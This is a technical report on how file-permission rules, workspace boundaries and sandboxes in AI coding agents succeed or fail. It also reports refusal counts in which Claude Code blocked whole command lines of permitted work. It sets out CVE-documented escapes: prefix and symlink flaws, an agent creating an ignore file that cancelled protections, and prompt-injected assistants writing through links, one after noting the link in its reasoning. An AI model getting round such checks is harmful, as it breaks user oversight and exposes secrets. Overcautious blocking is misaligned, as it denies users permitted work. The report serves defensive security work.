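Anthropic resolved an ambiguous pattern cautiously, as it did for symbolic links. If Ana allows edits to docs/\*\*, she probably means her own documentation, not the supplier's. She would probably want a rule denying reads of secrets/\*\* to cover a nested copy as well.

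Relative deny and ask rules match directories at any depth only when the pattern has a single directory name, such as secrets/\*\*. A deny rule for config/secrets/\*\* covers only that path under the current directory, so making a rule more specific can remove protection from nested copies. On July 18, 2026, Anthropic narrowed how hook conditions match. A hook with the condition secrets/\*\* used to run for directories of that name at any depth, but now runs only for the one in the current directory. Deny and ask rules kept their wider reach. Anyone who used such a hook as a guard had to rewrite its condition to keep the same coverage.

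Deny rules can also have exceptions, but an allow rule cannot create one. A deny pattern that begins with an exclamation mark makes an exception only to patterns earlier in the list, so Ana could block every file whose name ends in .env and then exempt sample.env. An exception cannot unblock a file if another rule blocks its whole directory. It also cannot cancel a rule anchored at the root of the disk, the home directory or the settings file's anchor, because Claude Code reads every exception relative to the current directory.

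An exception also works only within its own settings file. If Ana's company forbids .env in its centrally managed settings, an exception in the repository's settings has no effect on that rule. A stranger who prepares a repository can therefore use its settings to add restrictions, but not to remove any that Ana or her company has made.

### The new ignore file that cancelled Cursor's existing ones

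Cursor users can list files in an ignore file to keep the agent from reading them. GCVE's *CVE-2025-64110* (2025) describes a logic error in versions before 2.0 that let the agent create a new ignore file, which could invalidate the existing ones and let the agent read the files they protected. An attacker first needed a successful prompt injection, although the entry also covers the case of a malicious model.

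GitHub published the flaw on November 4, 2025. The description lists the affected versions as 1.7.23 and below, but the entry's product data lists every version before 2.0, which is the safer range to assume. GitHub scored the flaw 8.7 under CVSS 4.0 and NVD scored it 7.5 under version 3.1, both high. GitHub's score reflects a high loss of confidentiality, unlike the 2.3 it gave Claude Code's symlink flaws. On November 5, CISA recorded no exploitation but judged that an attack could be automated.

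The names in the old ignore file were correct, but once the rules no longer applied, the agent could request a protected file by its ordinary name. Better path matching would not have fixed this error. An agent can cancel a denylist if the files that define it are not well protected.

Bell Main's reviewer raised the same concern about Claude Code, because no deny rule covered the project's settings file or its hook scripts. Claude Code's file tools normally ask the user before editing settings files, but not in the mode that bypasses permission prompts. Anthropic recommends that mode only for isolated environments.

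### One remote folder under several names

Suppose Ana's company has a file server called files with a shared folder called team, and the folder contains keys.txt. Depending on the computer and how someone connected it, the same secret can appear under any of these names:

| Path | How it reaches the secret |
|---|---|
| \\\\files\\team\\keys.txt | Windows network path, which names the server |
| T:\\keys.txt | Drive letter that a Windows user has mapped to the share |
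| /Volumes/team/keys.txt | Mount point on a Mac |
| /mnt/team/keys.txt | Mount point on Linux |
| /net/files/team/keys.txt | Path that a Mac or Linux computer mounts automatically on request |
| /home/ana/Sync/team/keys.txt | Local copy that a synchronisation program keeps up to date |

Canonicalization doesn't reliably reduce the different names for a mounted share to a single path. A symlink contains a path that can be read and followed, but a mount doesn't. The kernel records that the share is attached at /mnt/team, and a path through that directory is already complete. Windows programs can look up the network path behind a drive letter, but the harness has to do this consistently.

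Inode numbers don't help much either, because they identify a file only within one file system, and two connections to the same server may appear as two file systems. The synchronised copy is a separate file on Ana's disk rather than an alias, with the same contents but its own inode. A deny rule for the server's copy doesn't protect the password in the local one, and if the agent edits the local copy, the synchronisation program may send the change back to the server.

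A rule that matches a file's name at any depth from the root of the disk is more reliable than one that names a directory. On Linux, a rule for every keys.txt covers /mnt/team, /net/files and the synchronised copy. On Windows, Claude Code converts drive letters into ordinary directory names before matching, so one pattern can cover a file name on every drive. A rule for /mnt/team stops working when someone mounts the share elsewhere. Similarly, if the company assigns T: to a different folder next year, Ana's rule will follow the letter to the new folder, much as Bell Main's rule followed the session.

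Users sometimes add such names to get around unrelated problems. In *Sshfs write to exist dir issue*, a thread on Cursor's forum, one user could not write to a remote folder from the editor, so they made a local symlink to it and worked through that. Another had mapped a drive letter to a network path. Both users were dealing with a file-writing bug, and no protection failed.

SynapseAI's *Session history not visible when workspace is on a mapped network drive* gives a second-hand report that two names for the same location caused a problem in version 2.1.81 of Claude Code's editor extension. The project was on a mapped Windows drive, and its earlier sessions disappeared from the list until the user linked the directory named after the network path to the one named after the drive letter. The report involves missing history rather than a permission rule, but a rule would have the same problem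 if one part of a program used the drive letter and another used the network path.

### Network paths in Claude Code

Claude Code runs a separate permission check when one of its file-reading tools tries to read from a network path. Anthropic defines a network path as a Windows path that names a server, or an automatic /net path on a Mac or Linux. Just looking up such a path can contact the server it names and, on Windows, send it the user's login credentials.

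A harness normally resolves a path before comparing it with its rules, but resolving a network path may itself cause harm. The harness therefore has to recognise a network path from its text and ask the user before resolving it.

From version 2.1.292, hooks, auto mode and allow rules can no longer skip the prompt, even if a rule permits every read. Claude Code refuses the read in the mode that never asks questions and goes ahead in the mode that bypasses prompts. Shell commands have a separate check, which on Windows prompts for approval of otherwise harmless commands that include a network path. In November 2026, Anthropic also made Claude Code skip network locations and links that lead to a network share when it searches on Windows for programs it starts itself, such as Git.

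Anthropic advises users to avoid the prompt by first giving the share a local path, either by mapping it to a drive letter on Windows or by mounting it under a directory such as /mnt or /Volumes. The user can then add the drive when launching Claude Code, which does not accept most network paths as working directories. The agent triggers the prompt if it requests the file by its network path, but not if it uses the mapped drive. This difference makes sense for protecting credentials, because the user has already chosen to connect to the server. But the prompt doesn't control which files on the share the agent may read, so Ana still needs a deny rule that matches the local path.

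Claude Desktop, Anthropic's desktop application, makes a similar distinction in the version for companies that use Anthropic's models through another provider's platform. Users can attach a mapped Windows drive as a workspace through the folder picker, but not a raw network path, and the agent can't attach a network drive by itself. Anthropic calls this restriction a security boundary. On a Mac, the application treats network mounts under /Volumes as local folders. An administrator can set an allowlist of folders that users may attach, and the application checks the resolved path against it.

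In July 2026, according to Anthropic's *Desktop and filesystem access*, the agent's file tools could read and write on an attached drive, but its shell commands ran in a sandbox that could not reach network shares. By November, shell commands could also use the drive if the user had mapped it and it was reachable before the sandbox started. If the user maps a drive later, shell commands cannot reach it until the sandbox restarts. An administrator who had relied on the earlier limit to keep scripts away from a share would need to check whether they can now reach it.

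### Windows rules that never matched

All of this is documented behaviour, but Claude Code also had a bug in how it handled Windows paths, which Anthropic fixed in version 2.1.162. Until then, permission rules written with backslashes, the normal Windows separator, never matched. This affected rules for network paths and for the home directory. Rules whose capitalization differed from the path's did not match either. Anthropic's *Week 23 · June 1–5, 2026* (2026) places the release in the first week of June.

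The deny rules failed silently, as they usually do. A Windows user who had denied a folder on the company's server in Windows' own notation would reasonably have assumed the rule worked. The same release also fixed a gap that let files covered by a Read deny rule appear in search results.

### Cloud folders

A cloud drive usually appears as a folder on the user's own disk. Anthropic's definition of a network path does not include such a folder, so reading it does not trigger the separate prompt. Ana can deny the folder like any other directory, but the sync program sets its location, and an update may move it.

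If the program leaves a symlink at the old location, recent versions of Claude Code on macOS and Linux also apply Ana's rule at the new one. If it leaves nothing there, the rule no longer matches any files. Ana can check whether the rule covers the new location by asking the agent to read a harmless test file in the folder, using the file's current, resolved path.

In Claude Desktop's allowlist, an administrator can enter the variable %OneDrive% instead of a fixed path, and each computer fills in the location of its own Microsoft cloud folder. If the variable has no value on a computer, the entry allows no folder there. Using such a variable would be riskier in a denylist, because an entry with no value would protect nothing.

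The risk described here follows from how the rules match paths and is not a reported bypass. Neither Bell Main's case nor the Windows failure involved a cloud folder.

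## Workspace boundaries that failed: allowlists in 2025 and 2026

A workspace boundary is an allowlist with one entry, the workspace directory, so unlike a deny rule, it should fail closed. In 2025 and 2026, however, researchers found about a dozen products in which an agent could read or write outside its boundary, usually because the product treated a file outside the workspace as if it were inside.

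### Two directories whose names begin alike

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is Anthropic's standard for connecting language models to outside tools and data through programs called MCP servers. Anthropic's reference filesystem server lets a model list, read, write and create files. The user names one or more allowed directories when starting the server, and the server should refuse requests for anything outside them. *EscapeRoute*, which Beber wrote for the security company Cymulate, reports two flaws in this restriction.

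In the first, CVE-2025-53110, the server tested only whether the requested path began with the same characters as an allowed directory. Suppose Ana allows /home/ana/shop and keeps pictures of her products next to it, in /home/ana/shop-photos:

| Requested path | Begins with /home/ana/shop? | Inside that directory? |
|---|---|---|
| /home/ana/shop/src/cart.js | Yes | Yes |
| /home/ana/shop-photos/logo.png | Yes | No |
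| /home/ana/taxes/2025.txt | No | No |

The comparison gets the second row wrong because it treats a path as a string of letters, while the kernel treats it as a list of names. If d is the allowed directory and p is the requested path, both already resolved, the two tests are:

```
text comparison:  p begins with d
containment:      p = d, or p begins with d + "/"
```

The slash marks the end of the directory's name, so "shop" no longer matches "shop-photos". A programmer can also split both paths at the slashes and compare them name by name, which avoids a special case for the root directory, whose path is already a slash.

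Ordinary testing would probably miss this mistake, because the check correctly allows files in the project and refuses files in unrelated directories. It fails only for a neighbouring directory whose name begins with the project directory's name. Such directories are common, since developers often copy a project before a risky change and add a word to the copy's name.

Beber found the same error (CVE-2025-54794) in the check meant to keep Claude Code within the current directory. OSV's *GHSA-pmw4-pwvc-3hx2* (2025) attributes it to "prefix matching instead of canonical path comparison". Canonicalization alone would not have fixed it, because /home/ana/shop-photos is already a canonical path. An attacker needed a neighbouring directory whose name began with the workspace directory's name, or a way to create one, and also had to get untrusted text into the model's context.

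Nine months after Anthropic fixed the server, the same mistake turned up in its TypeScript SDK, a library for building programs on Claude. The SDK's memory tool confines the model to one directory, but according to OSV's *GHSA-5474-4w2j-mq4c* (2026), its check left out the final slash. The flaw was new, having first appeared in version 0.79.0. Each product had its own code for the check, so fixing one did not fix the others.

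### A refusal that the server overruled

The server's second flaw, CVE-2025-53109, involved symbolic links inside an allowed directory. The server resolved these links and, if a link's target was outside the allowed directories, raised an error that should have ended the request.

But the same error-handling code also dealt with files that did not exist yet. A new file has no resolved path, so the server reasonably checked the directory that would contain it instead. The code did not distinguish between a file that did not exist and one that was outside the allowed directories. When a link led outside, the server correctly detected this, but then checked the directory containing the link, found that it was allowed, and approved the request.

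| Flaw | Product | Cause | Fixed version | CVSS 4.0 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-53110 | MCP filesystem server | Text comparison | 2025.7.1 | 7.3, high |
| CVE-2025-53109 | MCP filesystem server | Error handling for links | 2025.7.1 | 7.3, high |
| CVE-2025-54794 | Claude Code | Text comparison | 0.2.111 | 7.7, high |
| GHSA-5474-4w2j-mq4c | Anthropic's TypeScript SDK | Text comparison | 0.81.0 | 6.3, medium |

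The first safe version under the server's older numbering is less clear. The advisories for the two flaws, OSV's *GHSA-hc55-p739-j48w* (2025) and OSV's *GHSA-q66q-fx2p-7w4m* (2025), list versions before 0.6.3 as affected, but the CVE record for the link flaw, OSV's *CVE-2025-53109* (2025), lists 0.6.4 as the first safe version. All three list 2025.7.1 as fixed, so it is the safer minimum.

Beber reported both server flaws on March 30, 2025. Anthropic acknowledged them on May 1 and released the patch on July 1. When the Claude Code advisory appeared on August 4, Anthropic had already forced every version before 1.0.24, a release well after the one with the fix, to update.

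Two MCP file servers from other developers had simpler versions of the link flaw. filesystem-mcp 0.5.8 checked a path before resolving its links, according to GCVE's *GHSA-77JM-6QR9-XF3J* (2026), an ordering mistake that MITRE describes in CWE-180. fast-filesystem-mcp 3.4.0 did not resolve links at all, according to OSV's *GHSA-j893-m93w-jwjw* (2026), which rates the flaw as high severity (7.5 under CVSS 3.1). GitHub published both advisories on January 7, 2026, six months after those for Anthropic's server.

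### Six assistants and one kind of link

In July 2026, the cloud security company Wiz published *GhostApproval*, which reports that six coding assistants could write through a symbolic link in the workspace to a file outside it. A stranger's repository could supply both the link and the text that led the assistant to write to it. In the worst case, the stranger could run programs on the developer's computer.

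Some of the assistants asked for permission first but displayed only the link's name. Wiz classifies this under a separate MITRE entry, CWE-451, for interfaces that misrepresent critical information. Amazon Q Developer and Windsurf changed the file before offering to undo the change, and Augment didn't ask at all. Augment also read files outside the workspace through links and repeated their contents in the chat.

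| Assistant | What the user saw | CVE | Versions and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q Developer | An undo button, after the write | CVE-2026-12958 | Fixed May 27 in language server 1.69.0 |
| Google Antigravity | A prompt with the link's name | Pending in July | Fixed May 22; Wiz lists version 1.19.6 |
| Cursor | A proposed edit under the link's name | CVE-2026-50549 | Fixed June 5 in 3.0 |
| Augment | Nothing | None | Wiz lists 0.754.3; no fix by July 8 |
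| Windsurf | Accept and reject buttons, after the write | None | Wiz tested 1.9566; no fix by July 8 |
| Claude Code | A prompt with the link's name | None | Wiz lists 2.1.42; Anthropic disputed the report |

Wiz reported the problem to the six companies between February 12 and March 5. Cognition, which makes Windsurf, did not acknowledge its March 2 report until June 23. Mascellino (2026), in *GhostApproval Flaw Hits Six Major AI Coding Assistants*, advised Augment and Windsurf users to watch for updates because neither had shipped a fix.

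Amazon's flaw was in its language server, a background program that the Amazon Q plugins for several code editors share. According to AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026), the program did not validate symbolic links, and users who couldn't update had no workaround. Most users get the new language server automatically. Those whose networks block the automatic update can get the fix by installing plugin version 2.20 or later for Visual Studio Code, 4.3 or later for JetBrains, or 2.7.4 or later for Eclipse.

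Cursor tried to resolve the path before a write. When that failed, for example because the link's target did not exist yet, Cursor used the unresolved path and wrote to the file without asking, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-50549 Detail*. That is more serious than the account from Wiz, which reported the problem and describes a user accepting an edit displayed under the wrong name. The cause closely resembles the MCP server's link flaw. When either product could not resolve a path, it approved the link's own name, although that failure is a good reason to refuse.

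GitHub scored Cursor's flaw at 9.3 (critical), and OSV's *CVE-2026-12958* (2026) lists Amazon's at 8.5 (high). The two flaws were rated as equally damaging. Amazon's scored lower only because its rating treats the attack as happening on the user's own computer with some participation by the user, and Cursor's rating includes neither condition. As with Cursor's letter-case flaws, the gap is little evidence of which product was less safe.

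CVE-2026-39861, a Claude Code flaw separate from the disputed one, also involved links out of the workspace. According to GCVE, until a fix in version 2.1.64, Claude Code's sandbox let a confined command create such a link, and Claude Code itself, which runs outside the sandbox, could later write through it without asking.

### What the model had noticed

In several of Wiz's tests, the model worked out where the link led. Amazon Q identified the link in its reasoning and wrote through it anyway. Claude Code identified the file in its reasoning as a link to Claude's own settings, but the user then saw a prompt about what appeared to be an ordinary project file. (Wiz attributes an identically worded remark about a shell configuration file to both Claude Code and Augment, so one attribution may be a mistake.) A year earlier, Beber had seen Claude compare a directory it had just opened with the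 server's list of allowed directories and comment that the mismatch might be a security vulnerability.

The harness is in a better position than the model to warn the user because it can look up the link's target with ordinary code. The model would sometimes warn the user, but an attacker who can steer the agent through planted text may also be able to steer what it tells the user. In these products, the harness wrote the prompt from the path in the tool call, so whatever the model had noticed never reached the user.

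### Whether the user had consented

Anthropic closed Wiz's report on February 15, 2026, one day after receiving it, and marked it "Informative" rather than treating it as a vulnerability. Claude Code asks users to confirm they trust a directory before a session starts there. In Wiz's scenario, the user had trusted the directory and approved the edit. Anthropic replied that this was outside Claude Code's threat model, a position that makes the user responsible for the result.

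This argument has some merit. A person who trusts a hostile project faces greater risks than a misleading prompt, because the agent may well run the project's programs with that person's access rights. A warning about links would not make such a project safe.

Wiz answered that informed consent needs accurate information. If the prompt names one file and the agent changes another, the consent is "formally present but substantively empty". Wiz did not claim to have the definitive answer, but said that most vendors had treated the behaviour as a vulnerability. Three of the six had done so, or three of the four that had reached a decision. Amazon's bulletin also supports Wiz's position. The second flaw it covers, CVE-2026-12957, could run commands from a project's configuration files only after the user had agreed to trust the workspace, and AWS still patched it.

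Wiz's argument applies even without an attacker. Suppose docs/prices.txt in Ana's project is a link to a price list that her accounts department also uses. The agent asks to edit docs/prices.txt, and Ana agrees because she thinks it is a copy for the website. The edit changes the prices for the accounts department too.

Wiz has the better case on the narrow question of what a prompt should show. When Ana trusts a directory, she trusts what is in it, and such a link points outside it. Resolving one path also takes the harness almost no work, whereas Ana would otherwise have to check every file name in every prompt herself.

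The two companies also disagreed about when Claude Code began warning users. Wiz had written that versions from 2.1.173 resolved links and warned users before writes to sensitive files, and that Anthropic declined to discuss whether the report had prompted the change. On July 7, Anthropic told Wiz that the warning in the Edit and Write dialog had shipped in version 2.1.32 on February 5, nine days before the report, after an internal review. It added that the refusal to comment was an automatic reply.

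That answers the suggestion that Anthropic rejected the report and then quietly acted on it. But a discrepancy remains, because Wiz lists Claude Code 2.1.42, which is later than 2.1.32. The warning may not have covered the case Wiz tested, or Wiz may have listed a different version from the one in its screenshots. The February reply that Wiz quotes doesn't mention a warning either, although pointing to one would have been the simplest answer.

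### The same question in the editor extension

The argument started again in November over Claude Code's extension for Visual Studio Code, which has more than 30 million installations. *클로드 코드 VS코드 확장, 승인 창에 심볼릭 링크 목적지 안 보여줘* (송, 2026), a Korean news report, describes a security researcher's finding that the extension asked for approval when the agent followed a symbolic link out of the workspace, but showed only the path inside it. The command-line version of Claude Code already displayed the real destination. The researcher said version 2.1.322 of the extension still had the problem.

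Anthropic again closed the report as informative. By the researcher's account, it replied that the prompt was a sufficient safeguard and that the details it displayed were not part of the security control. This position goes further than the February reply, which relied on the user having approved a particular edit, and leaves it unclear what the user is approving.

The researcher asked why Claude Code would prompt about such links at all if trusting a workspace already meant trusting every link in it, and pointed out that a workspace can change after the user has trusted it. Git records symbolic links, so if someone takes over a colleague's account and adds one to a shared repository, everyone else gets it with their next update. The researcher advises that, until Anthropic changes the extension, users resolve the displayed path themselves before approving, and refuse if it leads somewhere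 unexpected.

송 traces this work to SymJack, research that the security company Adversa AI published in May 2026. Adversa found that six command-line agents could overwrite their own settings by copying a file onto a link. The six included GitHub's Copilot, OpenAI's Codex and Grok Build, none of which Wiz had tested. Claude Code asked for approval at that time, but named only the link. Adversa says that Anthropic rejected its report as out of scope and strengthened the command-line version of Claude Code weeks later.

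This account and Anthropic's date of February 5 can both be true, although they seem to contradict each other. Anthropic was describing the dialog for the Edit and Write tools, while Adversa's case involved copying a file, which an agent normally does through the shell. Adding a warning to one dialog does not automatically add it to the other, and the editor extension needs it too. Adversa advises developers to resolve links before deciding on permissions and to treat file operations in the shell as seriously as any other write.

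By the end of 2026, Anthropic's command-line program worked the way Wiz had asked, but Anthropic still did not class the missing destination as a vulnerability. As a result, the disputed Claude Code behaviour has no CVE number or listed fixed version, unlike the flaws in Cursor and Amazon Q, and a company that delays updates has no advisory showing which version it needs.

### Matching too much

Comparing the first letters of a path always errs by matching too much, which is how an allowlist fails, whereas a denylist fails by matching too little. A deny rule against /home/ana/shop would also block /home/ana/shop-photos, but this is fairly harmless because Ana would notice the refusal. With the same comparison, an allowlist entry for /home/ana/shop opens /home/ana/shop-photos without any message. Saltzer and Schroeder expected mistakes in a permission-based system to show up as refusals, which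 is true when an entry is missing but not when the program reads an entry too broadly.

An unresolved symbolic link can cause either error, so Claude Code now checks both the requested path and the resolved path against its rules. For an allowlist, that check would have blocked the links pointing outside the allowed directories in the MCP server and the six assistants. It would not have caught the flaws involving neighbouring directories, because the comparison itself was wrong and both paths would have passed.

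Most of these failures came from how the programs matched names, and the allowlist would have worked if the matching had been correct. Augment and Windsurf also lacked a real approval step, which better matching would not have fixed.

Allowlists also have weaknesses. They treat everything inside the workspace as safe to open, even if a stranger supplied it, and correct path matching did not help OpenClaw when the workspace contained a hard link to an outside file. A failed workspace boundary also exposes more than a failed deny rule, because the agent may reach anything Ana's account can, not just the files the rule named.

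The dispute about consent arose because these boundaries allow exceptions. A strict allowlist would refuse every write that leads out of the workspace without prompting the user, so the name in the prompt would not matter. Anthropic's setting of October 30, 2026 works this way, making the editing tools refuse all outside paths. Ana could turn it on, but she would then have to update the shared price list herself.

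## A research group's deny list, and what operating-system sandboxes add

A deny rule can name the right file and still not express what its author wants. *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not* (Roy, 2026) describes using Claude Code at the University of Iowa on a flow solver, a program that calculates how fluids move. The compiler, which turns source code into a runnable program, needs certain files to build the solver, but the agent must not read them. Roy wrote a long deny list to keep the agent out of those files. A sandbox blocks many of the routes that the list misses but, like the list, can't distinguish the compiler from the agent.

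### One file, two readers

The protected files contain the group's models of materials and chemical reactions. Some are unpublished, and others came with licences that let the group publish results but not share the algorithms. Anything the agent reads is sent off the computer as part of its conversation with the language model.

The agent tests each edit by running the compiler from its own shell, under the same user account. To the operating system, the user and path are the same whether the agent or the compiler opens a file. The only difference is that the compiler turns the contents into a program on the same machine, while the agent sends them to the model.

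Roy could use four mechanisms. The container, an isolated environment in which the agent runs, determines the agent's user account and which directories it can reach. The permission rules match a path or the text of a command, and the sandbox matches paths. An instruction file, which the agent reads at the start of each session, can state the whole rule but can't enforce it. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (Soldani, 2026) similarly calls instructions advisory and treats permission rules, sandboxing and operating-system isolation as separate layers of enforcement.

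### Five weeks of one deny list

Roy's deny list protected two things, a directory and a single file. Each rule paired one command with one of these targets. Roy revised the list four times in five weeks of ordinary use:

| Version | Rules | Command names | New names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14 | 10 | |
| First revision | 488 | 128 | 118 |
| Second revision | 540 | 141 | 13 |
| Third revision | 556 | 145 | 4 |
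| Fourth revision | 586 | 145 | 0 |

Each revision added fewer commands that Roy had overlooked, but the falling count in the last column doesn't show that the list was nearly complete. The fourth revision added thirty rules and no new commands, because fifteen commands already on the list had rules for the directory but not for the file. Counting new commands would never have revealed this bookkeeping error.

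The script that generated the rules kept a separate list of commands for each target, and nothing compared the lists. The rule language has no way to specify that two targets need the same protection. Roy now generates the rules from one inventory of protected targets, which closes this particular gap.

A list of 586 rules is also hard to check by reading. Roy contrasts the list with type enforcement, a design Boebert and Kain published in 1985, in which a table states what each class of program may do to each class of file. An empty cell denies access, so an auditor can read the whole policy from the table, and a forgotten entry blocks access.

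### Fifteen routes to the same contents

Roy then listed fifteen ways the contents of a protected file could reach the agent, and judged which mechanisms would block each. The container would block none of them, because the protected files were inside the project directory, which the agent needed to access.

| What covers the route | Routes | Kinds of route |
|---|---|---|
| Permission rules and sandbox | 2 | A direct read, and a program that re-encodes a file as text |
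| Sandbox alone | 7 | Scripts, shell features that open files, a symbolic link, and other ways of starting a listed program |
| Permission rules alone | 1 | The agent's built-in file-reading tool |
| Neither | 5 | A build step, the compiler's other output modes, version history, an MCP server, and a hook |

The seven routes in the second row get past a deny list that matches command text. A command might leave out the protected path or start a listed program under another name, or there might be no separate command to match. The sandbox checks the path when the program opens the file, regardless of how the command is worded.

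The five routes in the last row all use programs that the agent may cause to run. Version history creates a naming problem like the one with the synchronised copy of keys.txt on Ana's disk. Git stores its own copy of every recorded version, so the protected contents also exist in a place that no rule lists.

Roy considers the compiler route the most important. The sandbox must let the compiler read the protected files, and it can do that only by exempting the build commands by name. But some compilers can print a source file instead of compiling it, and the exemption covers that too.

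The table is based mostly on reasoning. It has sixty cells, one for each combination of route and mechanism. Thirty of them are in the container and instruction-file columns, which have the same value in every row because the container covers nothing here and an instruction file enforces nothing. Of the other thirty, four come directly from the rules, five come from Anthropic's documentation, and Roy inferred 21. Only two routes were tested, on a decoy project in July 2026, and Claude Code refused both. Nobody other than Roy checked the classification.

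At least one cell in Roy's table may already be out of date. Roy credits only the sandbox with stopping a read through a shell redirection, which feeds a file into a command, but Anthropic says Read deny rules have also covered files named in such redirections since version 2.1.257. Roy expects such changes and asks readers to rely on the general findings rather than individual cells. One of those findings is that a rule naming a path cannot distinguish between the programs that read the file.

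### What the refusals blocked

Long deny lists also block permitted work. Roy counted 64 shell commands that Claude Code refused over seven weeks in June and July 2026. In 54 of these, the agent had chained several commands on one line, and Claude Code refused the whole line even though only one command matched a rule. For example, when a rebuild began by deleting the old build directory, Claude Code also refused the configuration and compilation steps.

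Only four of the refusals concerned a protected file. Another 28 came from rules that confined the agent to certain places, and 26 from rules against destructive commands. Five were deliberate tests and one fitted no category. None of the refusals blocked ordinary work on the protected files, although Roy points out that a project whose protected files change every day would produce a different record.

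The record shows that a rule about a command is an imprecise way to control a read. But 54 out of 64 is not an error rate, because some command in each of those lines did match a rule, and the count excludes both the commands Claude Code allowed and refusals by the built-in file tools. The refusals were at least visible to Roy, unlike the fifteen missing commands.

### What it would take to tell the readers apart

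To enforce Roy's rule, a system would have to run a check when a program opens the file and identify that program. It would have to keep the compiler's permission from passing to other programs the compiler starts, and keep the agent from gaining that permission just by starting the compiler. It would also have to limit what the compiler prints. Roy found no system with all of these properties.

SELinux, the Linux security module that labels files, could deny the agent access to a file and still let the compiler use it if the two ran under different labels. But an ordinary user can't load a policy into the kernel, and the compiler's output would still reach the agent. A newer system tracks which process started which and applies the agent's restrictions to the compiler, so the build fails. The user can make an exception for the compiler, but the agent can then use that exception too.

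An ordinary user can approximate the rule with a second account that owns the protected files and runs the builds. The kernel then protects those files under every name, as it would any other user's files. The agent submits its code to the second account and gets back a filtered reply. The difficulty is in deciding what the filter should let through. An agent that sees only "passed" or "failed" can't correct its own errors, but the compiler's messages may quote lines from the protected files.

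Roy accepts those messages so that the agent can keep working, and has not closed the compiler route. The second account looks like the better choice for a group whose protected models rarely change. It is less suitable for a group that is still developing its models, because the agent would lose the quick feedback that made it useful.

### What other products say about programs

Several vendors document the same limit on their file rules. Roy quotes GitHub as saying Copilot's command-line program and its agent mode in editors "do not support content exclusion", the feature that keeps listed files out of Copilot. Roy also quotes Cursor as saying its ignore file can't stop the agent's terminal or MCP tools from reaching the listed code.

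LangChain, which makes software for building agents, documents a similar limit for its Deep Agents library.

| Product | What the file rules cover | What they do not cover |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Built-in file tools, recognised shell commands, redirections | Scripts and other programs that open files themselves |
| Cursor | The agent's access to files on the ignore list | The terminal and MCP tools |
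| GitHub Copilot | Code completion and chat | The command-line program and agent mode in editors |
| LangChain Deep Agents | Seven built-in file tools | Custom tools, MCP tools and shell commands |

LangChain's rules form a denylist by default, because the library allows any operation that no rule matches. It applies the first matching rule, so a developer who wants an allowlist has to put a rule that denies everything at the end. If an agent can run shell commands in the same storage that a path rule is supposed to protect, the library stops with an error instead of accepting a rule it can't enforce.

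Anthropic warns that a rule against a particular command "isn't a security boundary around the program", because the agent can start the same program in another form. Some file rules have no effect. Claude Code accepts a Write rule that names a path but never applies it, because it checks paths only against Read and Edit rules. A project's .claudeignore file also has no effect.

A mod, a plugin that runs its own code inside Claude Code, can approve a call that a deny rule blocks, so deny rules don't always take precedence. By default, mods can't do this on computers with centrally managed settings or in sessions that use a team or enterprise login.

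These limits follow from where the checks run. The harness can check the request to start a program, but once running, the program opens files directly through the operating system. Controlling which files it opens therefore requires checks in the operating system.

### How Seatbelt and bubblewrap enforce a path rule

Claude Code uses different sandboxing mechanisms on Macs and Linux. On Macs it uses Seatbelt, which is part of the operating system. When the harness starts a command, it supplies a profile that lists permitted and forbidden operations. The kernel checks this profile whenever the command or one of its child processes uses a file.

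On Linux and Windows Subsystem for Linux, Claude Code uses bubblewrap, which gives a command its own set of mounts. A mount hides whatever was at its path, so bubblewrap can make most of the disk appear read-only, mount the workspace on top as writable, and cover a forbidden file with an empty one.

Suppose such a cover lies over Ana's .env. A script that opens config.txt, a symbolic link to .env, reaches the cover instead of the secret, even though neither the script nor the harness refers to .env by name. But the cover hides only one directory entry, so a script can still read the secret through the hard link CHANGELOG.txt.

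Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* stresses that these limits also apply to any scripts, programs and subprocesses that a command starts. The file rules lack this coverage, but the sandbox provides it only for commands. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's own file tools, its hooks and its MCP servers run outside the sandbox, which accounts for three of the six routes that Roy's sandbox didn't cover.

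The sandbox is also off by default, and it doesn't run on native Windows. If a missing component stops the sandbox from starting, Claude Code runs commands unsandboxed, unless the user has configured it to exit instead.

Some commands can run outside the sandbox even when it is on. A user can exempt tools that don't work inside it, which Claude Code recognises by the text of the command. If a command fails in the sandbox, the agent may also retry it outside. The user or a classifier normally has to approve the retry, but an allow rule that already covers the command approves it without a prompt. A strict mode prevents these retries but keeps the exemptions. Exemptions and retries both bring back name matching, and an exempted command can do anything Ana can.

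### How a read denial reaches Claude Code's sandbox

By default, a sandboxed command in Claude Code can write only to the working directory, a temporary directory and any directories the user has added, but it can read nearly the whole computer. The sandbox is therefore an allowlist for writing and a denylist for reading, and Anthropic warns that the default leaves credential files readable. If Ana turned on the sandbox and did nothing else, a script could still read .env.

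Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, in a version from May 2026, says that Claude Code merges the paths in Read and Edit rules with the sandbox's own lists of denied paths. Her existing rule against reading .env therefore applies both to the Read tool, where the harness enforces it, and to scripts, where the operating system does.

Read deny rules carry over to the sandbox, but the sandbox's own list doesn't restrict the Read tool. If Ana adds .env only to the sandbox's list, scripts can't read it but the Read tool still can. A Read deny rule is therefore safer for any file that nobody should open.

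Paths also work differently in the two lists. A single leading slash means the root of the disk in the sandbox settings, but not in a permission rule. A developer who copies a path from one list to the other may protect a different place, as Bell Main did with a single dot.

Exceptions have become safer since May. In May, the documentation said that an entry allowing reads overrode one denying them. By October, the entry with the narrower path took precedence. If Ana denies reads of her home directory, allows them for the project inside it, and denies them for the project's .env file, the October rule keeps .env blocked. The May wording suggests that allowing the project would have made .env readable.

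Claude Code can also hide a credential from a program that needs to use it, which resembles Roy's problem. On Linux, a sandboxed command gets a placeholder instead of the real password or access key. The sandbox's network traffic passes through a program called a proxy, which replaces the placeholder with the real value in requests to servers the user has approved. On a Mac, Claude Code instead blocks access to a credential file that the user wants to hide this way.

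This works because a web service needs the credential only in the request, and the proxy can insert it there. A compiler needs the whole source file, so a placeholder would not help Roy. It would not help with the database password in Ana's .env either, because most database drivers don't use the proxy and can't connect from inside the sandbox.

Hiding part of a file also depends on a pattern that marks the secret. If the pattern matches nothing, Claude Code by default leaves the real file readable. Anthropic recommends changing this default when the file may contain a secret that the pattern misses.

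### Why Landlock cannot leave one file out

Landlock is a Linux kernel feature that lets a program restrict file access for itself and the processes it starts, without administrator rights. The program lists the kinds of access it wants the kernel to control, then adds rules that grant them. In an example from the kernel's documentation, a rule permits reading and running everything under /usr, and the kernel refuses writes there because no rule grants them. Landlock is strictly an allowlist because it has no deny rules.

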